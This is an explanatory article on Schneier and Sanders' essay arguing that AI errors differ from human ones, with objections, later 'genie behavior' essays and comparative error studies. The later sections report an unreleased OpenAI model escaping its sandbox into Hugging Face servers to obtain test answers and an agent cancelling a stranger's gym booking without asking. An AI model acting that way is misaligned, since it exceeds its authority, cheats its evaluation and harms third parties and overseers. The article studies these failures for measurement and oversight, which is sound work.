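# Schneier and Sanders on how AI mistakes differ from human mistakes

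## The argument of the essay

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a short essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, appeared on 13 January 2025 in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE. Schneier reposted it on 21 January on his blog, Schneier on Security, where readers soon began to dispute it. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI systems err in ways people do not, so the routines people use to catch one another's mistakes are poorly suited to AI.

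Schneier is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*. Sanders works on open technology for public policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Nathan Sanders*. They also wrote the book *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) together. They use the word "security" broadly enough to count a copyeditor or an appeal court as a security system. They also use a narrower term, "mistake-correcting system", for any routine that prevents or catches errors.

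They write mainly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM learns patterns from a very large body of text, then writes by repeatedly producing a likely next word given all the words before it. It contains no store of facts and no hand-written rules for composing sentences, as Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* It therefore produces true and false sentences by the same process.

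### What institutions know about human error

Schneier and Sanders list patterns in human mistakes that people have learned from long everyday experience. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, which is why most adults would make mistakes in calculus. Mistakes also cluster, so one calculus mistake probably has others near it. People make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. They often admit their ignorance too, and someone who gets calculus wrong is also likely to answer "I don't know" when asked about it.

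Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who does the same task for too long starts to make mistakes. Schneier and Sanders explain the reasoning for the casino and mostly leave the other cases to the reader, but the patterns of error behind them are easy to infer. Hospital staff write on the limb before surgery because confusing left and right is a familiar mistake that happens at a predictable point, so a pen mark made beforehand can prevent it. They count the instruments because a busy team loses track of objects, and two counts that don't match will reveal the loss. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two accounts. A clerk who miscopies a figure in one rarely makes the matching mistake in the other, so the books fail to balance. Copyediting and appeal courts rely on a second trained person being able to follow a sentence or a judgment and see where it went wrong.

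Most of these checks are practical because they focus on where people are likely to make mistakes, or on the signs those mistakes are likely to leave.

### Four claims about AI error

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in being weird. They set aside how often AI systems err and how much harm results. They do not number their claims, but the contrast can be divided into four, each of which could be true without the others.

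Schneier and Sanders argue that AI errors are spread fairly evenly across everything a model deals with, rather than clustered in particular topics. A model might be as likely to fail on a calculus question as to "propose that cabbages eat goats". In its strongest form, the claim is that human judgments of difficulty don't help predict where an LLM will go wrong. Suppose a document makes 100 statements, ten of them hard, and contains ten errors. If a person wrote it and eight of the errors are in the hard statements, a reviewer who reads only those ten statements finds eight errors. If the errors are spread evenly, the same reviewer finds one on average. Spot-checking the hard parts therefore stops working, and so do professional examinations, which rely on a few difficult questions to show that a candidate can also handle the easy ones.

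Long tasks make the problem worse. Schneier and Sanders give the example of a business problem, where the user must be sure both that a model can handle the factors that make a product profitable and that it "won't forget what money is". Nobody checks a human analyst for that. If each step of a fifty-step analysis had an independent 1% chance of such a lapse, about four in ten analyses would contain at least one, and a reviewer would have no reason to check any one step before another.

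Checks on human mistakes also rely on people to say when a problem is beyond them, as when a junior doctor calls a senior one or a clerk refers an unusual case to a supervisor. Schneier and Sanders argue that an LLM gives no such signal, because it sounds just as confident when it is completely wrong as when it is right. The technical term for this is poor calibration, meaning that stated confidence doesn't match how often the answers are right. A well-calibrated forecaster who reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred questions gets about eighty of them right.

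A system's expressed confidence can be unreliable in two ways. If the system overstates its confidence by a steady margin, users can learn to adjust for it, and the less confident answers are still the ones to check more closely. If it sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, no adjustment helps. Schneier and Sanders describe the second problem. Escalation then fails because nothing triggers it, and so does any rule that relies on the system abstaining (declining to answer or saying "I don't know" instead of guessing).

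Schneier and Sanders say less about fatigue. They write that AI errors come at seemingly random times, and later that machines do not tire or grow frustrated as people do. Together, these remarks imply that time on the job does not predict AI errors. Rotating dealers, capping shifts or checking late-day work more closely would then not make AI safer. Of the safeguards lost, these matter least, because a worker that never tires has advantages, and one of the remedies Schneier and Sanders propose depends on that tirelessness.

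The remaining problem is that AI mistakes are weird. Chatbots have told people to eat rocks and add glue to pizza, mistakes that even a tired or underinformed cook would not make. Such errors threaten checks that depend on foresight. Surgical teams count their instruments because someone could imagine a clamp being left inside a patient, but no one adds a checklist item for a mistake that no one would think of. It also becomes harder to find errors by reviewing the reasons for a decision. An appeal court looks for the fault in the judge's reasoning, but an LLM can give a plausible explanation for an answer that had no good reason behind it.

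Absurd mistakes are easy to see, which counts against this fourth claim. Any reader would notice a cabbage that eats goats. The claim matters most where no person reads the output, or where the absurd step is deep in a long piece of work whose conclusion looks normal.

### Where AI errors look human

Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the weirdness of LLMs is more human than it first appears, and they name three oddities that have human counterparts. *Strange Errors and Familiar Flaws*, United Nations University's retelling of the essay, lists a study for each. Those studies, and the others from before 2025 on the same points, concern models that newer ones have long since replaced.

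One oddity is prompt sensitivity, which means that a small change to a prompt, the text a user gives the model, can change the answer a great deal. Schneier and Sanders reply that survey researchers see the same effect in people. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, measured the effect by giving a model an input and *n* altered versions of it, then counting how many of the *n* + 1 answers matched the most common one. If that count is *f*, the sensitivity is 1 − *f*/(*n* + 1), so eight matching answers out of ten give 0.2. Across the models and styles of prompt they tried, higher sensitivity was strongly associated with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.88.

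Suri and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT responds to framing as people do. They described a medicine either as one that helped 70 of 100 patients or as one that failed to help 30 of 100, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7. ChatGPT gave 5 in all eleven trials with the first description and 4 in all eleven with the second. People's average rating was also lower with the second description, at 4.6 compared with 5.2.

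But the comparison with opinion polls covers only part of the phenomenon. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 a few worked examples and asked it to label text as positive or negative. Reordering the examples alone could move accuracy from 54%, close to chance, to 93%. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still tests for the effects of changes as slight as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", or "A." to "A)". Pollsters worry about phrasing, but they would be surprised if capital letters changed a result much. Progress has also been uneven. In the tests of *ProSA* (2024), five advanced models were robust on relatively simple questions but still sensitive on harder ones. *Promptception* (2025) reports that certain phrasings notably reduced accuracy for some open-source models that handle images as well as text.

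Schneier and Sanders also concede that LLMs' apparent preference for familiar answers "perhaps" resembles the availability heuristic, the human habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. LLMs seem to favor words that were common in their training data, such as "America" when the question is about somewhere more exotic. Zhao and colleagues had found this pattern in GPT-3, which often answered "America" when the correct answer was a rare name. When the model sorted texts into fourteen equally common categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

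The evidence for the human parallel is less direct. Suri and colleagues asked ChatGPT and human participants to choose between two phones. One was cheaper and slightly better rated by experts, but the prompt added that the boss's brother had bought it and seen it break within a week. ChatGPT chose the other phone in all 20 trials, as did 14 of 20 people. This shows that a vivid story in the prompt can influence a model's choice, which is different from a bias toward words that were frequent in training.

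Finally, Schneier and Sanders concede that some LLMs, like people, lose track of information in the middle of long documents. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was often highest when it was at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and in the worst case it fell below the 56.1% the model scored with no documents.

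The content of a sentence affected recall as well as its position. Machlab and Battle (2024), in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent*, hid a single sentence in pages of unrelated essays and asked GPT-4 Turbo to retrieve it. Recall was perfect for a sentence about a company's patent, 93.7% for one about the best thing to do in an invented town, and 68.2% when the town was San Francisco, because the model drew on its training data about the real city instead.

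Schneier and Sanders add that researchers had already made progress on this problem by training models on more examples of retrieval from long texts. In *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, An, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on questions whose answers lay at random positions in the text. The gap between its best and worst positions was 13.9 points, compared with 56.2 in the model they started from and 32.1 in GPT-4 Turbo. In *LooGLE v2* (2025), a small Llama model's score rose from 16 to 24 as the testers restored text they had cut from the middle of documents, so it was making some use of that material. The problem persisted after the essay appeared, however, and *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) presents another method for making performance more even across positions.

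These last two concessions weaken the first claim. Favoring common answers and missing information in the middle of long texts are both regular patterns, and a reviewer who knew of them would check the rare names and the middle pages first. Zhao and colleagues measured GPT-3's lean toward certain answers by feeding it an empty input such as "N/A", and correcting for that lean raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The first claim holds only in a narrower form, that AI errors do not cluster where a person's would.

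### Two lines of research

One way to restore the old checks is to train LLMs to make mistakes more like people's. Schneier and Sanders point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say was arguably responsible for ChatGPT's breakthrough. People rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model toward the kind they approve of. Schneier and Sanders propose using similar methods to penalize mistakes more heavily when they are less intelligible. Raters would have to grade wrong answers as well as reject them, so that a model would get a much larger penalty for saying that cabbages eat goats than for a slip in long division.

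Making a model's errors more human-like can leave fewer of them uncaught than reducing their number would. If existing checks catch 90% of human-like errors and 40% of weird ones, they miss 10 errors from a model that makes 100 human-like ones and 30 from a model that makes only 50 weird ones.

The alternative is to accept the kinds of errors LLMs make and build new systems to correct them. Schneier and Sanders write that some methods used for human mistakes partly carry over. Making an LLM double-check its work prevents some errors, but the benefit is limited because it can produce hollow explanations. They also propose asking the model the same question repeatedly in slightly different wordings and combining the answers, a method that has no human equivalent because people would not put up with it.

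Prompt sensitivity is useful here because a wrong answer that depends on how a question is phrased should change when the question is rephrased. If a model had an independent 20% chance of error on each wording, a majority of five answers would be wrong about 6% of the time. The gain disappears if the model makes the same mistake under every wording. The four claims don't rule that out, since errors on unpredictable topics can still recur each time someone asks.

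For now, Schneier and Sanders recommend confining AI decision-making systems to applications that suit their actual abilities, while keeping the possible consequences of a mistake in mind. They note that institutions already tend to keep people who make random and incomprehensible mistakes out of decision-making positions, though such mistakes are rare in people and often a sign of more serious problems. The essay's own premises make their recommendation demanding. If errors are scattered and come without warning, a model's good record on hard cases is weak evidence about easy ones, and whoever chooses the application has to ask what harm a single unnoticed error could do.

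## Objections to the essay, and Schneier's later view

Technology writers praised the essay, and their readers argued with it. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it on the day of the repost and called it "entertaining and informative". Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, endorsed the argument and added that people may be less equipped for the problem than they realize. A Slashdot thread on the essay drew 114 comments, many of them about American politics. The comments are useful as statements of readers' positions, but one reader's session with a chatbot is weak evidence of how models behave in general.

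### A moving target

Ray Dillinger, commenting under Schneier and Sanders' essay on Schneier's blog, warned readers against building a business or a career on its observations. Dillinger wrote that models change greatly in two years and each generation makes different mistakes in different proportions, so anyone who adapts to one generation's errors will meet new ones in the next. Some apps for detecting AI-generated material could recognize only a kind of AI that was already obsolete when the apps came out. Publicity speeds up the change in errors because developers read about them and fix them, so an error may be about to disappear by the time it is known well enough for someone to build a check against it.

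This is a serious problem for checks that target particular errors, such as a filter that blocks advice to eat rocks. It matters much less for checks that don't require knowing the error in advance, such as double-entry bookkeeping or asking a model the same question in several wordings.

Dillinger's point also supports the essay in one respect. Hospitals and casinos could refine their checks over generations because people kept making the same mistakes. If AI errors change every two years, nobody will have that long to study them. But the point weakens the essay's account of AI errors. That account describes the models of early 2025, and researchers have to test it again on later ones.

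### People who are confidently wrong

Other readers thought the essay was too generous to people. One Slashdot commenter found LLMs strikingly similar to very confident humans, and recalled visiting a renowned expert at Amazon who gave an answer the visitors knew was wrong. A Hackaday commenter who had worked on a company's AI assistant compared AI errors to "a rush job done by amateurs". This commenter had reduced the assistant's errors by treating the model like a new hire, who will fail with a 500-page manual but cope with one page of instructions for one task. If the comparison holds, managers already know most of what they need to supervise AI.

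But amateurs' work usually looks amateurish, so a reviewer knows to read it closely. A reviewer who relied on appearance would not check an AI's polished work, which can also contain basic mistakes. Another Hackaday commenter asked ChatGPT to show a calculation and got neatly typeset steps, one of which gave 4000/50 as 200 instead of 80. A programmer on Slashdot found that a model with expert knowledge of Makefiles, which contain instructions for building a program, still made a beginner's mistake in one.

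Amateurs' mistakes are also easier to predict. A commenter under Schneier and Sanders' essay remembered a licensing exam in which many of the wrong options were the results of common errors. Examiners can write such options only because they can predict how candidates will go wrong. The overconfident expert at Amazon is a single case and doesn't refute Schneier and Sanders, who claim only that people often admit ignorance when they make mistakes. To settle the point, researchers would have to measure how closely confidence follows accuracy in people and in models.

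### Whether "mistake" is the right word

Some readers objected to the essay's use of the word "mistake." Clive Robinson, a frequent commenter on Schneier's blog, argued in a comment on the essay that only something capable of avoiding a mistake can make one. In his view, LLMs cannot reason, so a wrong answer from one is like an unlucky roll of the dice. He argued that calling it a mistake leads people to expect understanding that LLMs don't have.

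But the essay's argument doesn't depend on that understanding. A commenter called Day, on the same page, defined a mistake as a deviation from expected behavior that exceeds some threshold. That definition covers a clerk, an LLM and a faulty adding machine alike, and a ledger that doesn't balance will reveal a wrong entry from any of them. If LLMs don't reason, there is even less cause to expect them to err where human reasoning fails.

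Others objected that the word puts the blame in the wrong place. One Hackaday commenter wrote that the people who make, sell and operate AI are the ones making the mistakes, and that they don't want to be responsible for them. Robinson feared that politicians would use AI to avoid blame, and mentioned the Horizon affair, in which the UK Post Office held branch managers liable for shortfalls that its own accounting software had produced. Liability matters because a company that pays for errors has a reason to look for them, but a hospital that accepts full liability for its AI still has to decide which outputs a doctor should reread.

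In April 2026, the writer and investor Om Malik asked why people absorb technology failures blamed on humans but react so differently when the failure is a machine's. Malik does not cite Schneier and Sanders, but one of his explanations is close to theirs. He writes that security audits and incident reports are built around "the known shape of human failure", that nobody has a comparable record for AI, and that a model that has learned something wrong can repeat the error in every codebase it touches. He also argues that people expect machines to be perfect and judge their lapses more harshly, and that blame presupposes an intention that machines lack. These last two explanations concern how people react after an error has been found, while Schneier and Sanders are concerned with whether anyone will find it.

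About two weeks later, Malik (2026) partly withdrew his argument in *What’s wrong in my thinking about Errors?*. Courtney Nash and John Allspaw, who specialize in how complex systems fail and recover, had objected to his premise. As Malik understood Nash, people don't really forgive human error, but use the phrase "human error" to close an investigation, which hides faults in the surrounding system. A reader who had investigated mining incidents said that "The worker put an arm in the machine" was never an acceptable finding, because investigators still had to ask whether the guard was missing, damaged or so awkward that workers removed it.

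The same criticism applies to Schneier and Sanders, who explain human mistakes mostly by the person's state and AI mistakes by the model's nature. Someone following Nash and Allspaw's approach would also ask who gave the model the task and what information the model lacked.

### Ordinary safety engineering

The most developed alternative to the essay's view comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They do not answer Schneier and Sanders directly, but they disagree with them on the main point. They write that mistakes come from "a lack of capabilities or information", and that standard safety engineering, such as testing, "should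 be similarly effective for averting AI mistakes as for human mistakes".

Schneier and Sanders cite AI advice to put glue on pizza as a sign of how strange AI errors are. Shah and colleagues attribute the same error to a failure to recognize sarcasm, which led the system to pass on a joke as serious advice. That is an ordinary cause, and a more capable model might avoid the error.

Greater capability is therefore their main remedy. Where developers need more assurance, they can keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes or introduce it in stages, as makers of self-driving cars do. They can also use a shield, a separate system that verifies each action before the AI carries it out. A shield helped one AI system for cooling data centers keep conditions within a safe range.

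Shah and colleagues also argue that defenses designed to stop attackers should stop mistakes as well. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody can foresee an absurd error, since a defense that stops a clever attacker doesn't depend on anyone predicting the exact method. They see two settings where a mistake could still plausibly cause severe harm. One is research in which an AI develops a dangerous technology without realizing the danger. The other is military use, where competition could push commanders to deploy AI despite the risks.

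Much of the disagreement disappears once the paper's scope is clear. Shah and colleagues define severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and they acknowledge that safety practices look so successful partly because this bar is high. Schneier and Sanders set severity aside and write about copyediting and bookkeeping. Catastrophes could be very rare even if small errors regularly got past the people meant to catch them. Few offices have defenses against a determined attacker, and a shield needs a definition of "safe", which is easy to state for a cooling system but hard for a legal opinion.

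Testing also works on scattered errors, but it gives limited information about them. A system that passes 1,000 randomly chosen test cases without a failure probably has a true error rate below about 0.3%. That could still mean up to about 3,000 errors in a million decisions, and the test doesn't show where they are. Shah and colleagues base their claim of similar effectiveness on how well these practices have worked on human mistakes, an inference that Schneier and Sanders dispute.

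### Agents that behave like genies

Shah and colleagues count a harm as a mistake only if the AI system did not know that its output would cause it. In 2026 Schneier, now writing with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, turned to the failures of AI agents, and these failures often don't fit that definition well. Agents are LLMs connected to tools such as browsers or bank accounts so that they can act as well as write. Software usually fails by freezing or crashing, but Schneier and Raghavan argue in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026) that agents "increasingly fail by continuing down a path you don't want".

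In the most dramatic example, an unreleased OpenAI model taking a hacking test in July broke out of its isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers. Schneier and Raghavan write in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) that filtering out bad instructions would not have helped, because the instructions were fine.

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan use the term "genie behavior" for an AI agent carrying out a request as worded but not as intended, as genies do in folklore. Their example is a request for coffee. A friend who agrees to get you one will pour a cup or buy one, and won't bring raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup, even though you never ruled those out. An agent might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. Longer instructions cannot fully solve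 the problem, because no one can list every exception.

Schneier and Raghavan distinguish two types of genie behavior. In the Dionysus type, named after the god who gave King Midas his golden touch, the agent takes the user's words literally and delivers something the user never wanted, as in the plantation example. In the golem type, named after the clay guardian of Prague, the agent delivers what the user wanted but causes a lot of damage along the way.

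In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Schneier describes a real case from a gym in Australia. Andrew, fourth on the waitlist for a class, asked his agent whether it could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation, tested this on the person in first place, and reported that Andrew was now third. It could not reverse the change, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency. (*AIs as Modern Genies* gives a more dramatic version, in which the agent gets its user into a full class.) Some of Schneier's commenters doubted that the incident happened, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

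It mostly fits the golem type, since Andrew did want to move up. It also partly fits the Dionysus type, because he asked whether something was possible and the agent went ahead and did it.

The proposed Genie coefficient would measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the agent did. Schneier and Raghavan give rules for scoring it but no formula:

- Human judges decide whether the agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean.
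- Test tasks contain tempting shortcuts, and some have no honest solution.
- The two types get separate scores and a combined one, based on the agent's worst behavior.
- Each failure counts in proportion to the harm it would cause.
- Testers repeat the tasks with different harnesses, the ordinary code that controls which tools a model can use and how freely.
- The score also takes account of whether the job gets done, so that an agent can't earn a perfect result by refusing everything.

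Weighting mistakes by harm can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose that in 100 attempts at the gym task, one agent cancels a stranger's place three times, while another makes ten class bookings further ahead than the gym allows. The first agent is better by a simple count. But if a cancellation counts ten times as much as an early booking, the first agent scores 30 and the second 10, so the first is worse.

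Schneier and Raghavan expect agents to improve, as they have at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions planted by an outsider), and want to use the coefficient to track that progress. The tests would carry some risk. In a comment under their proposal, Robinson objected that giving an agent real tools and a strong temptation inside a walled-off system closely resembles the test from which OpenAI's model escaped.

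*The Genie Problem* (2026), from the newsletter EHO Musings, makes a more basic criticism. It locates the fault in "unobserved authority", meaning that someone gave the agent broad powers and didn't watch how it used them. Its author would measure whether an agent asks for approval before it takes a consequential step beyond its authority. In the gym case, the test would be whether the agent stopped before canceling another customer's place. This is easier to judge than what Andrew reasonably meant, although the author admits that it is hard to separate harmless decisions from consequential ones. The author is less fair in accusing the proposal of relying only on clear instructions and well-aligned models, since Schneier and Raghavan want to vary the harness to find out which limits keep an agent in line. ASD's advice after the incident, to give agents only low-risk tasks and review what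 they do, was closer to the newsletter's.

By the end of September Schneier was complaining that journalists called almost any unexpected AI behavior "hacking". In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (2026), he also objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it takes responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, often the AI companies. He worries much more about human hackers who use AI than about AI acting on its own.

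His view of responsibility is hard to reconcile with the July proposal, under which users are responsible only for the plain intent of a request and anything beyond it counts as the AI's misbehavior. Chris Heinz, another commenter on the Schneier and Raghavan proposal, replied that a builder who uses steel known to fail 10–15% of the time can't excuse a collapsed bridge by saying nobody intended it. The two positions are compatible if the protection covers ordinary users and not the companies that build and test agents, but Schneier does not say so explicitly.

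### A second kind of error

The proposal for the coefficient does not mention the 2025 essay, so readers must infer how the two relate. Schneier and Raghavan do not count plain failures, such as giving second-quarter figures to someone who asked for the third quarter's, as genie behavior. By that rule, a model isn't behaving like a genie when it forgets what money is or claims that cabbages eat goats. The later work therefore extends the 2025 argument to a second kind of error without changing the original claims.

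The claim that AI errors are weird applies best to genie behavior, since a gym would hardly think to forbid a member's software from removing strangers from a waitlist. The claim that errors are scattered fits poorly, because in many of Schneier and Raghavan's examples the agent first meets an obstacle, such as a sold-out flight, a failing software test or a full class. If that pattern holds, genie behavior clusters where an agent has no legitimate way to complete its task, and a reviewer could start with what the agent did after a system refused its request.

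AI's tirelessness, which made repeated questioning a practical remedy in the 2025 essay, is part of the danger in the 2026 essays, because an agent will keep trying other routes to its goal without checking back. The gym agent told Andrew plainly what it had done, but only after it had removed the other customer, so a check that relied on its report would have come too late.

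## Are AI errors scattered, and do they come without warning?

Since the essay appeared, researchers have measured several things that Schneier and Sanders took from everyday experience with chatbots. The results are easy to misread because "AI errors look human" can mean three things: a model fails the same tasks as people, it fails different tasks but in a familiar way, or it shows doubt when it is about to be wrong, as people often do. A model can resemble people in one of these respects and differ from them in another.

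### Which tasks people and models fail

In the most detailed comparison, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to abstract puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, usually two to five, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

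The human answers came from an existing collection covering more than 1,700 people. For the machine answers, the researchers ran two open-weight models (which anyone can download), Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, ten times on each of 400 puzzles. They ran GPT-OSS at high, medium and low reasoning effort, which affects how much working the model writes out before it answers, so there were four configurations in all.

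Different puzzles were hard for people and for models. LeGris and colleagues ranked the 400 puzzles by success rate for people and for each model configuration, then compared the rankings using a correlation on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and the configurations, and 0.49 to 0.82 between one configuration and another.

Human judgments of difficulty have a correlation of about 0.3 with a model's ranking, so they are a poor guide but still some help, accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation. In its strongest form, the essay's first claim implies that they are no help at all, which would mean a correlation near zero.

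The errors were not spread evenly either. After the researchers set aside unreadable grids, near misses and plain copies, Qwen had 575 wrong answers from only 145 of the 400 puzzles. If those errors had fallen at random across all its attempts, about 315 puzzles would have had at least one. A person would often not have picked out the puzzles where the errors clustered. Another model's record was a better guide, which also matters when one model checks another. Three of the four configurations are the same model, though, which must explain some of the agreement.

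Part of the gap between people and models may come from the format. People saw colored shapes, while the models received each grid as rows of numbers, and a pattern that is obvious in one format can be hard to find in the other. ARC also covers only one kind of task, so it can't test the essay's contrast between a model's skill at calculus and its errors about what goats eat.

### How they go wrong

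To compare the errors themselves, LeGris and colleagues tried to reconstruct the rule behind each wrong answer. They started with the correct rule, written as a short program in a language designed for these puzzles. They gave an LLM this program and one wrong grid, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would produce that grid. They ran each edited program and kept it only if its output matched the wrong answer, allowing up to two cells that differed in all but the smallest grids.

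In one puzzle, the correct rule turns every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. People's most common wrong answer matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red instead. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

Models made the same kind of mistake as people. The reconstructed rules for both tended to be simpler than the correct one, and many fit only some of the examples. The most common fault in both was relying on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. The table covers the wrong answers that the method could reproduce on the 400 puzzles.

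| | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-OSS, high effort | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 59.9% | 80.6% | 72.3% | 51.0% | 25.0% |
| Extra simplification, in percentage points | 13.9 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| Rule fits some examples but not all | 22.1% | 33.6% | 33.0% | 19.6% | 14.7% |
| No recognizable link to the correct rule | 22.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 22.8% | 33.4% |
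| AUC, machine errors against human ones | – | 0.58–0.61 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.74–0.77 |

"Extra simplification" is how much shorter the programs became, beyond the shortening that the same editing procedure caused on correct answers. The last row shows how well three classifiers could tell a configuration's errors from people's errors on the same puzzle. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

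The two configurations that were more accurate than people made errors that the classifiers could barely distinguish from human ones. They also made the fewest errors with no recognizable link to the correct rule. That is the closest the study comes to measuring weirdness, and by that measure their errors were less weird than people's. This is evidence against the essay's fourth claim, and it fits Google DeepMind's position that AI mistakes come from a lack of capability or information.

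The evidence behind the AUC figures is limited. They come from the 56 puzzles on which people and every configuration failed at least once, so they exclude puzzles that only people or only machines got wrong. The classifiers also had far fewer errors to train on for the stronger configurations (197 and 236, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones), which may explain some of the difference. Some error patterns did differ. Programs for machine errors added arithmetic such as doubling in 10–16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people, who more often left out a drawing or coloring step.

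A bigger limitation is that the method reproduced only about half of the wrong answers, 49% for people and between 51% and 63% for the models. It could replace lines of a program but not add any, so it would miss errors more elaborate than the correct rule. It would also miss answers that followed no coherent rule, so if some AI errors are bizarre, many of them are probably among the answers it failed to reproduce. But the share it failed to reproduce was no larger for the models than for people, so the study provides no evidence that models make more bizarre errors.

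In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam answers by high-school students to 14 mathematics problems, and 224 LLM answers to the same problems. They took the passages where answers lost marks and used a model to convert each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The LLM errors formed tighter groups, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.33 for the students' errors, on a scale that reaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated.

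This result is compatible with the essay, because errors can be scattered across topics and still cluster tightly by type. Schneier and Sanders mean that human errors cluster by topic and AI errors don't, while Mao and colleagues measured clustering by type. Suppose a model often drops minus signs. A reviewer would know what to look for, but the errors could turn up anywhere in trigonometry, sequences or geometry. A student who never understood conic sections might make ten different mistakes, all in that chapter, so the reviewer would know where to look but not which mistakes to expect.

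The researchers' prompt asked each model to solve the problem as a high-school student would, not to make mistakes, so the errors in the "synthetic" answers were the model's own. But the answers came from only seven small models, which each attempted every problem two or three times. Repeated attempts by one model are likely to resemble each other more than the work of different students. The researchers also write that they selected student answers to cover a broad range of error types, which would make the human errors look more varied. When they removed the models from the Qwen family, the LLM score fell from 0.52 to 0.42, still above the students' 0.33. The direction of the result is believable, but the sampling probably accounts for some of its size.

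The same experiment suggests that human answers can be strange to AI, just as AI answers can be strange to humans. When Gemini 3 Pro marked the answers, its score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' work and 12.8% of the LLMs' work. Two human markers never differed by that much on a sample of 50 student answers.

In an older study, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested whether models choose the same wrong answers as students. They used 3,202 multiple-choice questions in subjects from biology to reading comprehension, each with three wrong options and a record of what students had chosen. When a model picked a wrong letter, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the wrong options. When the researchers instead had the models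 rate the text of each option without seeing the others, the match fell to 39–44%.

Models and students are therefore drawn to some of the same mistakes, though far from all. The models were small or middle-sized ones from 2024. The multiple-choice format also left little room for strange errors, because a model that erred had to pick one of three wrong options that an examiner had written to be tempting. It could not answer, for example, that cabbages eat goats.

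### Effort, fatigue and chance

The puzzle experiment may show a machine counterpart to fatigue. When LeGris and colleagues lowered GPT-OSS's reasoning effort from high to medium to low, its accuracy fell from 72% to 51% to 25%. Its errors also changed, as its rules became simpler and fit fewer of the examples. A tired person might similarly settle for the first idea that seems to work.

Low reasoning effort resembles fatigue in its symptoms. But fatigue builds up over a shift, and the worker may not notice it, while an operator chooses the effort setting and can look it up. Every attempt in the experiment started fresh, so GPT-OSS's performance had no chance to decline over time. The result therefore doesn't show that time on the job predicts AI errors, so it doesn't contradict the essay's claim about fatigue. It does weaken the practical conclusion that institutions have nothing like a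 dealer's shift length to watch. An office that lowers the effort setting to save money knows when it did so, and should expect more mistakes afterward.

High effort led GPT-OSS to give more answers that were unfinished or contained no readable grid, which anyone can see are failures. These made up 411 of its 1,153 failures at that setting, compared with 38 of 2,040 at medium effort.

Schneier and Sanders also write that AI errors come at seemingly random times, and the evidence supports this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers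 used 26 of its airline tasks. They scored the agents on twelve measures of reliability, which cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how predictable failures are, and how much harm failures do. Over that period, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

One of the twelve measures is outcome consistency, the degree to which an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task. The researchers ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's result is the average over all tasks.

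Equally accurate agents can have very different consistency scores. An agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20% scores 1. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs on every task is just as accurate but scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and its users can't learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

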